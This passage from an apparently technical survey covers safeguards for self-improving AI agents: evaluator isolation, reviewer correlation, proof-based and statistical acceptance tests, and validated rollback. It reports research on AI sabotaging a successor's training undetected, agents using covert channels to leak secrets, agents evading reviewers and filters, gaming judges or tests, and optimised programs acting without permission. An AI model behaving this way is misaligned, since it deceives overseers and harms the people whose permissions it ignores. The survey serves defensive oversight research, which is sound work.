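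Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least common mechanism* addresses this problem by advising designers to minimize the mechanisms that several users share and depend on. The company could give the evaluator its own copy of every function and library it uses, and run it on a separate machine. Engineers would then have to make many repairs twice, and the evaluator would miss improvements to the agent's copy. Freezing the evaluator and everything it depends on, and updating them together only between epochs, keeps some of the benefit of sharing. Iacob and colleagues did not compare shared code with separate code, so it is unknown how large the drawbacks of separation are.

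### Why a second reviewer may add little

Requiring two approvals helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses a fraction *q* of harmful changes, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a harmful change is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

Two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of bad changes will together miss 1 percent if their errors are uncorrelated. They will miss 5.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 10 percent, the same as one reviewer alone, if it is 1.

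Pairing weak reviewers also helps little. If each accepts 85 percent of faulty patches, as the earlier DeepSWE reviewers did on one comparison set, at least 70 percent of faulty patches will get past both, however different the reviewers' mistakes are.

Models from different companies can still share blind spots, as Zhou's panel of three judges did. Pu and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that some exploits by AI research agents also got past a separate panel with no members in common. Some exploits went undetected even when the auditors had full records of the agents' work and repeated the tests on unused data.

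A better remedy is to give the second reviewer different evidence. If one reviewer reads the patch, the other could run it on cases that the agent did not write. They should not both rely on the agent's own report, since an agent that runs the experiments, calculates the scores and writes the report can mislead every reader in the same way. The last DeepSWE reviewer applied each patch to a scratch copy and was much better at rejecting failing patches than the first, which judged from the text alone. Iacob and colleagues did not isolate the effect of applying the patches, so this comparison is only suggestive.

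The company can measure whether reviewers tend to miss the same faults by planting known faults and recording which ones each reviewer misses. A reviewer that catches fewer faults may be the better second reviewer if it catches the ones the first misses.

### The limits of human approval

Saltzer and Schroeder use the word *prescript* for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. An approval button serves this purpose only if the person exercises judgement. If the agent proposes 160 changes a day, an engineer who does nothing else for eight hours has three minutes for each. Nearly all the changes will be harmless, so approving them without reading will usually turn out fine and can easily become a habit.

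Work on the self-improving systems described so far did not measure how quickly reviewers' attention declines, so the company would have to measure this itself, and the planted faults would also help with that. If an engineer finds nine in ten of them on Monday and four in ten on Friday, Friday's approvals are much less reliable.

The usual remedy is to send reviewers fewer changes so they can spend more time on each. Suppose 1,000 changes include five harmful ones, and the reviewers have 50 hours. If they spend three minutes on each change and catch a fifth of the harmful ones, they will find one on average. If an automatic filter sends them only 50 changes, including four of the harmful ones, they can spend an hour on each. If they catch three-quarters of those four, they will find three. At these catch rates, the filter is worthwhile as long as it flags more than about 27 percent of the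 harmful changes (0.20 divided by 0.75).

Pu and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. Some combine automatic warning signals within a fixed budget for human review. Another, selective escalation, automatically decides which cases to refer to a person and limits how often the automatic decisions would disagree with human labels. That limit depends on the accuracy of the filter's confidence estimates, and it applies only to disagreement with people, who may be wrong.

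Filters also create a new target for attacks. Pu and colleagues cite some that adapt to the escalation rule, so a filter that flags 80 percent of ordinary faults may flag far fewer once the system has learned what triggers a review. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged changes would let the company detect this.

People can also review faster if they get better evidence. The AgentMonBench benchmark tests whether a monitor can find an agent's important decisions, including undisclosed changes, and point a user to the evidence. A method that organises the agent's actions by their sources improved both abilities in most of the settings tested. Limits on the size of an edit, such as Infinity Machine's maximum of 12 files, also make review faster.

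Performance figures alone are not enough to justify approving a change. RSI Control Arena, another test that Pu and colleagues describe, had AI systems secretly sabotage the training of a successor model. Some attacks succeeded without lowering performance on the assigned task, so a reviewer who looked only at the score would have approved the result. Monitors that could read the systems' reasoning detected more of the sabotage but still missed some.

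### Reading the evaluator and editing it

Permission to read a file and permission to write to it are separate, and each creates its own risk for the evaluator. An agent that can edit the tests can remove the ones it fails. If it can only read them, it can still write code that returns the expected answers without fixing the bug. Locking the tests prevents the agent from removing them, and hiding them makes it harder for the agent to write code that only matches the expected answers.

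Iacob and colleagues lock the scoring code and hide the validation results from the meta agent. The DeepSWE code reviewer reads the task and the patch, but not the benchmark's tests or the reference solution. It makes sense to hide the tests from the reviewer too, because agents that exchange feedback can pass information to each other. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with fixed weights developed covert channels and leaked confidential information, despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages.

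Hidden tests also become less secret each time the company reports a result. A yes-or-no decision conveys at most one bit of information, so 20 decisions can reveal at most 20 bits. A score on 100 tests can take 101 values and so convey about 6.7 bits, which means 20 scores can reveal up to 133 bits. The REUSE method therefore tells the search only whether it has promoted a version, which also helps support a statistical guarantee about accepted changes.

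Huang and colleagues found that research agents told to evade review adapted to detailed feedback without changes to their weights. The feedback combined decisions, reasons and past history, so the experiment does not show how much harm the reasons alone did. Even without feedback, selection can still favour a version that happens to exploit a fault in the hidden tests.

Secrecy also makes honest improvement harder. An agent that learns only that its change failed cannot tell whether the change broke a feature or ran too slowly. The company can provide separate practice tests with full results, but running them can take many tokens. In the DeepSWE search, the meta agents could request up to 16 training results for each new version. These runs used 446 million of the 587 million tokens used before the search produced its best coder.

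Write protection creates a different problem, mainly for people. The agent may notice that a test is wrong but has to wait for a person to correct it. If the test is also hidden, the agent cannot report the error. The company can reduce both problems by regularly moving old hidden tests into the practice set and replacing them with new ones. The agent can then study the old tests and report mistakes, while people check whether the same mistakes affect the tests still in use.

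## Proofs and statistical tests for accepting a change

Permissions determine who may install a change, but the approver still has to judge whether it is an improvement. If the coding agent passes four more of its 100 tests after an edit, the edit may have helped or the gain may be due to chance. The approver can require a mathematical proof that the change helps, or accept statistical evidence with a known risk of error.

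### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It begins with a program that acts in the world and a *proof searcher*, which tries out proofs based on a list of axioms, the statements that the machine takes as true. The searcher looks for a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep running the current program})$$

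Here *u* is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, accounting for the resources used for computing. When the proof searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite the searcher too.

The current program would keep looking for rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. The proof also covers the changes the new program would later make, because they affect the total reward. This is why Schmidhuber's design needs no separate, protected level of software to supervise the rewriting.

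The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if the current function favours the change, as with Everitt's realistic agent. This condition doesn't prevent input tampering. In Schmidhuber's standard example, rewards reach the machine as inputs, so it would accept a rewrite that provably led it to manipulate those inputs.

The axioms must describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and how the environment responds to the machine's actions. If an axiom is false, a proof based on it may lead the machine to accept a harmful rewrite. For the coding agent, engineers could write down the hardware and the code exactly. But nobody has axioms for proving that a new line in a prompt will lead a model with billions of weights to fix more bugs.

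The search would also take far too long. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks as the program gets longer. In a language with 10 instructions, a program of 50 instructions gets a share of about 10⁻⁵⁰, so the searcher may need about 10⁵⁰ times as long as the program would take on its own. For these reasons, no practical version of the machine exists.

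Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program's results have a given non-trivial property. Neither theorem rules out proofs about particular programs. For example, Schmidhuber suggests that it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worthwhile.

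### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

Suppose the current agent wants to hand over to a successor that uses the same axioms, *T*, and makes a change only after proving from *T* that the change is safe. The current agent cannot list the successor's future changes, so it would like to prove in general that they will all be safe. It knows that *T* will prove each one safe. To conclude that each one is safe, it needs a further step:

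*If T proves that a change is safe, then the change is safe.*

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent *T* can prove this step only for changes it can already prove safe, even though the agent already relies on *T*. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls the resulting problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

To see why the theorem holds, let *S* be any statement, such as "deleting the tests is safe", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*". Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence *L* that refers to itself and means "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*". The following reasoning uses only *T*:

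1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*", because that is what *L* means.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* also proves "*T* proves *L*".
3. Together, these two results give a proof of *S* in *T*.
4. By the assumption about *S*, it follows that *S* is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if *T* proves *L*, then *S*. This is *L* itself, so *T* has now proved *L*.
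6. Since *T* has proved *L*, *S* follows.

A system that could prove the trust step for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. This obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the original system.

The obstacle may prevent the machine from proving that some obviously good rewrites are useful, if their value depends on trusting what the new program will later prove. This does not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality result, which concerns rewrites that the machine has already proved useful.

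One partial solution gives each successor weaker axioms. The agent's axioms can include a statement that everything provable in a weaker system is true, and that system can include the same statement about a still weaker one. An agent with 100 such levels can approve a chain of 100 successors, but the last successor cannot approve another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed *parametric polymorphism*, in which every generation has the same axioms, which contain an unspecified number *κ*. An agent may trust its successor's proofs only after replacing *κ* with *κ* − 1. The chain of trust is still finite, but the axioms do not fix its length.

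Removing the limit altogether can cause a different failure, the *procrastination paradox*. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates it with an agent that must press a button at some point but may leave the task to a successor. If every version can prove that the next one will get it done, every version can put it off, and no version ever presses the button.

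Another partial solution uses probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and comes to trust its own future probabilities. But this result applies in the long run and does not establish how soon a real system could rely on it.

### False acceptance over many tests

A company that tests each change does not need a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound, but it has to accept some risk of error. Suppose the agent proposes 100 useless edits, and the company tests each at the 5 percent level, so that a useless edit has a 5 percent chance of passing. About five will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

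$$1-0.95^{100}=0.994$$

Many systems use a weaker rule, keeping any edit that scores higher than the current version. If the company tests both versions again for each edit and ties are rare, about 50 of the 100 useless edits will pass. Far fewer pass if the current version keeps its old score, because a lucky score is hard to beat. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the rule to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that happens to look significant.

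If the company knows in advance that it will test 100 edits, it can test each at the 0.05 percent level. The chance of any false acceptance is then at most 5 percent, even if the tests are not independent. But the number of edits to a self-improving system may not be fixed in advance, and the company may want to stop a test early when the result looks clear.

### Tests that allow repeated looking

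If the company checks the results during an ordinary test and stops as soon as they seem significant, it is more likely to get a false positive. When there is no real difference, applying a standard two-sided 5 percent test at ten evenly spaced points will still find one about 19 percent of the time. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its stated error rate however often the company looks.

One such test works like a series of bets. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a certificate based on this method. The company starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on each new task. Let *Xᵢ* be 1 if only the new version passes task *i*, −1 if only the old one passes, and 0 if they do equally well. After *n* tasks, the stake is

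$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

The company must choose the size of the bet, *λ*, between 0 and 1 before it sees the results. With *λ* = 0.5, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the edit is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. At the 5 percent level, the company accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20.

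Eight wins without a loss raise the stake to 25.6, which is enough to accept the edit. With one loss, the edit needs ten wins. A test with a sample size fixed in advance could accept the edit after five wins without a loss, since a useless edit would win all five only 3 percent of the time. The betting test needs three more wins because it can be stopped at any time.

### An error budget for an unlimited series

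To cover an unlimited series of edits, the company can give each test a smaller share of one error budget *δ*. One schedule that Wu and colleagues suggest is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

where *k* counts the tests. These shares add up to exactly *δ*, so the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful edit is at most *δ*. With a budget of 5 percent and the same bets as before, the requirements are:

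| Test | Allowed chance of error | Stake needed | Wins needed without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

The 100th test allows about 1/5,000 as much error as the first but needs only about three times as many wins. The company must reserve each test's share of the error budget before it sees any results, and count failed and interrupted tests as well. If the agent could reset the counter, it could return to the easiest test at any time. Wu and colleagues therefore protect the budget records along with the evaluator, the test data and the code that issues certificates. The evaluator must also stay the same, because a certificate issued under one scoring standard does not apply to another.

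They tested the idea on a small numerical problem where they could calculate the true value of every setting. A rule of accepting any change that did well on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. They also tried their method on an image-recognition model, where it certified one update and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts are far too few to measure its error rate.

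A certificate for a trained model applies only to that model. To certify the training method, researchers have to run it several times and compare the results, since one good model may be luck. Similarly, showing that a coding agent has improved does not show that its updater has improved.

A strict error limit can make tests so demanding that nothing passes. Suppose the company has 200 tasks and divides a 5 percent budget equally among 30 edits. One fixed-sample test in *Statistical Gödel Machines* accepts an edit only if the observed gain exceeds

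$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 600}{200}}\approx 0.25$$

or 25 percentage points. To accept a gain of 5 points, it would need more than 5,000 tasks. This test allows for the worst possible variation in scores. Another test in the same paper counts only tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. With 200 tasks, it would accept a gain of 5 points if the new version won ten tasks and lost none, but not if it won 15 and lost five.

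### Allowing a limited share of mistakes

A company may tolerate a few bad edits if most of those it accepts are good. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, present a method called TRUST that limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the system substantially worse. The allowed chance of error in round *t* is

$$\alpha_t=\rho_t B_t(R_{t-1}+1)$$

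up to a fixed maximum. *B* is the remaining budget, *ρ* is the fraction to spend now, and *R* is the number of changes accepted so far. Spending 0.01 of the budget allows a 1 percent chance of error before any acceptance and up to 10 percent after nine acceptances, because one mistake would then be a smaller share of the total.

A language model helps choose *ρ* by judging how promising each change looks before the test. A poor judgement may waste the budget, but the limit still holds. The company could therefore let the agent influence *ρ*, as long as the agent couldn't alter the budget or the test. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9 percent with the model's advice and 43.8 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error.

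Gao and colleagues compared five acceptance rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, using two models. They ran each combination of benchmark and model five times, with 30 rounds per run. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes that did not improve the test score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher validation score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
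| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | None accepted | 0.0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

The strict rules, which try to prevent even one false acceptance, accepted only three updates across all runs. Accepting any change that raised the measured score gained almost as much as TRUST, even though nearly half of the accepted changes did not help. Careful testing therefore made little difference to the average final score, but it made progress much steadier, reducing the average largest fall in score during a run from 5.0 points to 0.05. That steadiness would matter to a company that uses every accepted version for real work.

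The formal limit is much looser than the 2.8 percent result. With the experiment's settings, it allows up to 30 percent of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. The limit also depends on a correction for reusing the same test tasks, since later edits may fit those tasks by chance. In one combination, removing the correction raised the share of bad acceptances from 10 to 23 percent. The researchers, who were testing their own method, do not yet know how to use data to choose the right size for this correction.

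### SEA's certificates and experiments

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system built at JPMorgan Chase that places tests of this kind inside a coding agent. SEA has four layers. The first is a frozen base model. The second is a small *steering adapter* that chooses among written strategies, such as "localize and edit early", by adjusting the probability of each. The third is a versioned scaffold that holds the prompts, tools and limits on the agent's steps. The fourth consists of controllers that are outside the other three layers and propose and judge changes.

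For a scaffold edit, the controller runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It then calculates

$$\text{adjusted gain}=\text{lower bound on the gain}-\varepsilon W$$

and accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. The lower bound stays valid under repeated looking. *W* measures how far the edit shifted the whole range of rewards, and *ε* determines how heavily to penalise that shift. If the lower bound is 0.03, *W* is 0.08 and *ε* is 0.5, the adjusted gain is −0.01, so the edit fails unless the tolerance allows a small loss. After each round, the controller records a certificate with its decision, the error budget it spent and other measurements.

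The penalty is needed because an installed edit changes what the agent does, and therefore the data that the company later uses to judge it, which ordinary tests don't account for. Sengupta takes *ε* as a setting because SEA cannot reliably estimate it while running. The individual statistical methods have published proofs, but whether their guarantees still hold when the agent generates its own data and proposals is an open conjecture.

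The experiments do not test the certificates for scaffold edits. Sengupta switched off the certificate gate in the full runs because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for all the other controllers together. When he ran the gate alone, it accepted no edits.

The full runs used 52 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, the complete system solved 34, compared with 29 for a control that had the same scaffold but no active algorithms. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28, compared with 24. Each figure comes from one run. A run with only the scaffold gate active solved 36, but Sengupta says it was effectively the control, since the gate accepted no changes. Two runs of nearly the same system differed by seven tasks, so chance could explain the complete system's gains of four and five.

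In a smaller example, testing ruled out a plausible repair. Many of SEA's code edits failed because the text they were meant to replace did not match the file. The cause seemed to be stray plus and minus signs copied from a list of changes, and a person might have added a rule to strip them. SEA tested that rule on 34 failed edits and rejected it because it repaired none. Most of the edits targeted code that an earlier patch had already replaced.

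### What a higher score leaves open

Even if a gain is real, the score does not show what kind of gain it is. The logic-gate experiment involved two kinds, faster search and wider reach. Lu identifies a third, in which the agent starts using a previously optional tool by default. Wider reach matters most to an auditor checking whether an edit has given the agent new capabilities.

Lu proves that an edit cannot extend what the system can do unless it widens either what the agent may use or what the acceptance check accepts. An auditor can look for these two changes directly. For example, suppose the old agent loaded three tools by default but had permission to use ten, and the new agent loads all ten. If the acceptance check is no more lenient than before, the new agent cannot solve any task that the old one could not have solved with all its permitted tools.

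Repeating a check makes it more reliable without widening the range of changes it accepts. By Lu's bound, if a randomised check is wrong at most a third of the time, a majority vote of 101 independent runs is wrong at most 0.4 percent of the time. Votes from several language models may not be independent because the models can share mistakes.

A successful edit can also damage the system's ability to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a system that changes itself whenever it can prove an immediate rise in utility. If the utility function rewards fitting existing data and having a more flexible model, a long series of proven improvements can leave the system unable to generalise. A coding agent might do something similar by storing the answer to every practice task in a growing memory. Each answer would raise its practice score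 but might not help it fix new bugs.

In their main theorem, Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps its guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever the source of the data, exactly when a single finite limit on *VC dimension* applies to every model family the system can reach. VC dimension measures a model family's flexibility. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels.

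The *Two-Gate rule* accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The new model must come from a family whose VC dimension stays under a limit set in advance, and its error on validation data must be at least 2*ε* + *τ* lower than the current model's. If every measured error is within *ε* of the true error, the true error then falls by at least *τ*. For example, with *ε* = 0.02 and *τ* = 0.01, a change must reduce a measured error of 0.30 to 0.25 or less.

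This rule is hard to apply to large models because it needs so much data. If the VC dimension is capped at *K*, the rule requires about *K*/*ε*² validation examples, ignoring constants, so a cap of 1,000 and an *ε* of 0.02 would require about 2.5 million. Neural networks with billions of weights can have far higher VC dimensions and often generalise well anyway, because real data is much easier than the worst case. A system that exceeds the cap therefore loses the guarantee but may still learn. The theorem also assumes that all the data comes from one unchanging source.

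### Certifying a score or a property

A change can pass a valid statistical test even when the score being tested is misleading. Zhou's model, for example, got more answers past its judge without getting more of them right. A test of the judge's score would have confirmed that gain, and more data would have strengthened the result. The test tasks may also differ from users' tasks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore defines a reliable change as one that raises expected reward on users' tasks, which a company can estimate only if its test tasks represent them.

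Formal proofs can cover other requirements, such as a ban on writing to the evaluator's folder. If ordinary code checks every action before carrying it out, the proof need not predict what the language model will do. *SEVerA*, by Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, applies formal specifications to agent programs written by a language model. *VeriSEA* (2026), a closely related paper, reports no violations of the specified constraints in its tests and better performance than unconstrained systems. The tests included following company policies when using tools.

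| Method | What the guarantee covers | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Higher expected utility if the axioms are true | Specified property |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Higher average score on a stated source of tasks | Score |
| TRUST | A limited share of accepted changes that lower the score substantially | Score |
| SEA | No proven guarantee when the agent generates its own data | Neither |
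| Lu's condition | No new tasks within reach | Specified property |
| Two-Gate rule | Lower error on data from the same source, with limited flexibility | Both |
| SEVerA | Compliance with a written specification | Specified property |

The company could prove that the scaffold never writes to protected folders and use a statistical test to decide whether an edit helps the agent fix bugs. The proof would cover only the actions named in the specification. If the specification left out the log markers that the scorer reads, an edit that removed them could pass both checks.

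## Re-testing and rollback after a change has been accepted

A change can pass a sound test and later become unsafe because conditions change. Suppose the coding agent must check with a permission service before it edits a customer's files. To save time, it stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of the customer's access token changes. The service then adds a feature that lets a head office withdraw a branch's permission. The branch's token keeps its old version number, so the agent keeps editing files it no longer has permission to edit.

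*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments on this kind of fault. The team is different from the one that built the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it reuses some of that system's code.

### A permission check that becomes outdated

The programs in these experiments read session data, write files inside an allowed folder, use tools that need approval, or act with a user's consent. Each test mixes requests with events such as a withdrawn permission. The test environment records every protected action itself, so an unauthorised action is recorded even if the program leaves it out of its output. A fully correct program must also complete the permitted requests, so a program that refuses everything fails.

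Each history begins with a correct program. A fixed language model then edits it in rounds, producing two new versions each time. In most runs, the model's instructions are to lower the cost while keeping every permission rule. It has no access to the hidden tests that measure the outcome.

In the experiment on changing rules, a full permission check takes 12 units, while looking up a token's version number and performing a protected action take 1 each. Ten requests therefore take 130 units if the program checks permission each time, but about 32 if it checks once and then only compares version numbers. This shortcut is safe as long as every change in permission also changes the version number.

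Across 72 histories, three models optimised programs for four rounds, with the full set of tests used in each round. The researchers then introduced a rule that made permission depend on an upstream grant or on the classification of a resource, neither of which affects the token's version number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol optimised, 22 now acted without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail to do permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original program also stayed correct in all 72 histories, because it checks the permission service on every request.

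Three separate decisions determine what happens next: which program may run, what the system does when no program passes, and which program the model edits next.

### What may run

An archive keeps old versions available as starting points for new edits, but it also keeps their old scores. Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of keeping old scores in 48 histories, using search code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, a similar open-source program. The new permission rule took effect after round 8. At round 20, the researchers split each history into two branches. They kept the stored scores in one branch, and in the other they re-tested the whole archive and updated its scores. Both branches ran to round 60.

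| Selected programs after 60 rounds, out of 48 | Stored scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

The main tests include the new rule. The independent tests combine events in ways that played no part in editing or selection.

All 22 affected archives already contained a correct program. In one history, a program from round 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored 0 on the current tests. The same archive held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13, but the search still selected the round 3 program at round 100. After a refresh, the search switched to the round 13 program before the model had written any new code. The Red Queen Gödel Machine erases old scores when its evaluator changes, and the same precaution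 makes sense when the rules change.

All 22 failures came from histories that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, but the problem isn't specific to that model. The researchers repeated the experiment with Sonnet as the editor and Casbin, an existing program for enforcing access rules. Selecting by stored scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe, while selecting by current tests left none unsafe.

Re-testing finds only the faults that the tests cover. One program was still unsafe after the refresh because it stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. After a permission change, checking request A updated the shared number, so the old approval for request B looked current. The main tests did not include that sequence.

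Stored results can remain useful if the requirements stay the same. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 1,929 stored evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive six times each. In 23 cases, the stored verdict differed from all six re-runs, but the same agent still came first and the three variants of the system kept their ranking. The best agent had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so a few wrong verdicts were unlikely to change the choice. The company could therefore record which version of the rules each result applies to, and re-test when the rules change or when a service the agent depends on changes.

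Which program the company re-tests also matters. In the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues separately varied whether the parent had to pass the current tests and whether the running program did.

| Must pass the current tests | Unsafe programs running at the end, out of 72 | Rounds with an unsafe program running, out of 432 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 132 |
| Parent only | 22 | 132 |
| Running program only | 0 | 0 |
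| Both | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the parent gave the model a safe program to edit, but the system still chose which program to run using old scores. In 123 of the 132 unsafe rounds, the system already had a newly written program that passed the current tests. Testing the running program increased tests per history by 23 percent.

### What happens when nothing passes

A faulty program can stay in service even after a test reveals the fault. A *keep rule* replaces the current version only if another version passes, so the current version stays if every version fails. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with returning to the original program, using the same failed programs, new proposals and test results for both. Among 42 failed programs, both proposals also failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in 8 with Sonnet. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left the unsafe program running, while returning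 to the original restored safety.

This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the researchers knew that the original was correct. In a separate analysis, no program passed in 25 of 432 recorded rounds, and the keep rule left an unsafe program running in 14 of those 25. All 14 came from three histories edited by Qwen3 Coder, so they do not give a reliable estimate of how often this situation arises.

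Returning to the last version that passed its tests can be unsafe if the rules have changed since then. In each of the 72 histories, the researchers took the most recent program that had passed all the old tests and ran it under the new permission rule. The program was unsafe in 20 histories, wrong in some other way in 15 and fully correct in 37.

They therefore propose *validated rollback*, which restores a stored version only if it passes the current tests, and pauses the system if none passes. To test the pause, they introduced a receipt requirement that made every stored program, including the original, fail in 24 histories. The model wrote a correct replacement within one round in 23 histories and within two rounds in the other. During that extra round, the keep rule ran an unsafe program, whereas validated rollback ran nothing. A pause prevents unauthorised actions but also stops permitted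 work, so the company should decide in advance which tasks can wait.

### What the model edits next

The company can run one version of the program while the model edits another. It could run the original while the model repairs the faulty version, or keep running a working version while the model starts again from the original.

Zhang and colleagues gave three models 42 failed programs that those models had produced earlier. For six rounds, each model edited either the latest version or the original, with the same tests, feedback and rule for keeping edits. Editing the latest version left 14 programs unsafe, while editing the original left one. A likely reason is that the faulty program contains a shortcut that the model may preserve, whereas the original still contains the full check.

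The benefit was much smaller for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs whether it edited the original or the latest version. Sonnet left one program unsafe when it edited the latest version and none when it edited the original. Most of the difference in the first group came from Qwen3 Coder.

Starting from the original also did not prevent new faults. Of 72 histories of consent tasks that began with correct programs, 63 became unsafe at some point when the model always edited the original, compared with 61 when it edited the latest version. After 12 rounds, however, 7 were unsafe when the model edited the original, compared with 48 when it edited the latest version.

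### Savings, and the limits of the study

The largest experiment followed 288 histories for 12 rounds under each rule. The table compares each program's final running cost with that of the original.

| Rule | Fully correct at the end, out of 288 | Average cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the latest version, full tests from round 4 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original, full tests from round 4 | 269 | 47.9% |
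| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |
| Validated rollback | 288 | 43.5% |

Some of the 60.9 percent came from leaving out necessary checks. The repair to one consent program added a single comparison between the stored consent and the current state. On a test of four requests, this raised the cost from 16 units to 50 and stopped both unauthorised actions.

The savings of over 43 percent are partly due to redundant checks in half of the starting programs. In the 48-history experiment, the median saving after a refresh was 47.9 percent compared with an original program that had redundant checks, but 16.6 percent compared with a program that checked permission once per request. The table also excludes the resources used for testing. If each version handles only one batch of work, testing uses more resources than the changes save. At 100 batches, validated rollback still lowers the total,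 including testing, by about 35 percent.

These are small programs with exact permission rules, and each history began with a correct version. The language model and its editing procedure stayed fixed, so the experiments do not cover a system that rewrites its updater or rollback rule. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents on existing airline and retail customer-service tasks. After a user withdrew permission, agents proposed unauthorised changes in 16 of 168 cases before repeated editing and in 14 afterwards. The study therefore gives good evidence of how a failure can persist, but not of how often this happens in ordinary use.

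Re-testing also assumes that the tests work. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, describe a platform for self-improving agents at the software company Uniphore. A judging model on the platform was supposed to give lower scores to unbalanced training sets, but it gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was, and reported no error. Wang and Qi recommend removing the property that a judge is meant to measure and checking that its score changes. The company could run this check before relying on a re-test.

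### What a rollback must restore

The simplest rollback restores a saved copy. In an experiment with an airline service agent, Wang and Qi found that restoring the old prompt brought the agent's results back to their normal variation between runs. Without the saved copy, a model had to write an edit to reverse the change. After three such attempts, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain.

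Restoring a saved prompt does not fully undo a change that also affected other parts of the system. If an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the system afterwards contains only the 60, so someone must have recorded the 30 beforehand. An undo instruction that always restores 30 would be wrong on a machine where the limit had been 45.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had a model write scaffold changes for 600 tasks, with instructions for undoing each change. Of the 478 changes that improved capability, 197 had undo instructions that failed when tested from varied starting conditions. A recovery program with access to the correct earlier state reversed only 48 of these 197 when it was limited to settings, prompts, tools and routing. When it could also restore files, network connections and the order of processing steps, it reversed 191. Most of these changes were therefore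 reversible in principle, but the original recovery method covered too little of the system.

The company should rehearse a rollback before it installs the change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery package that may include the earlier configuration, tool versions and the steps for converting memory back to its old format. Such preparation seems rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

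### What a rollback cannot undo

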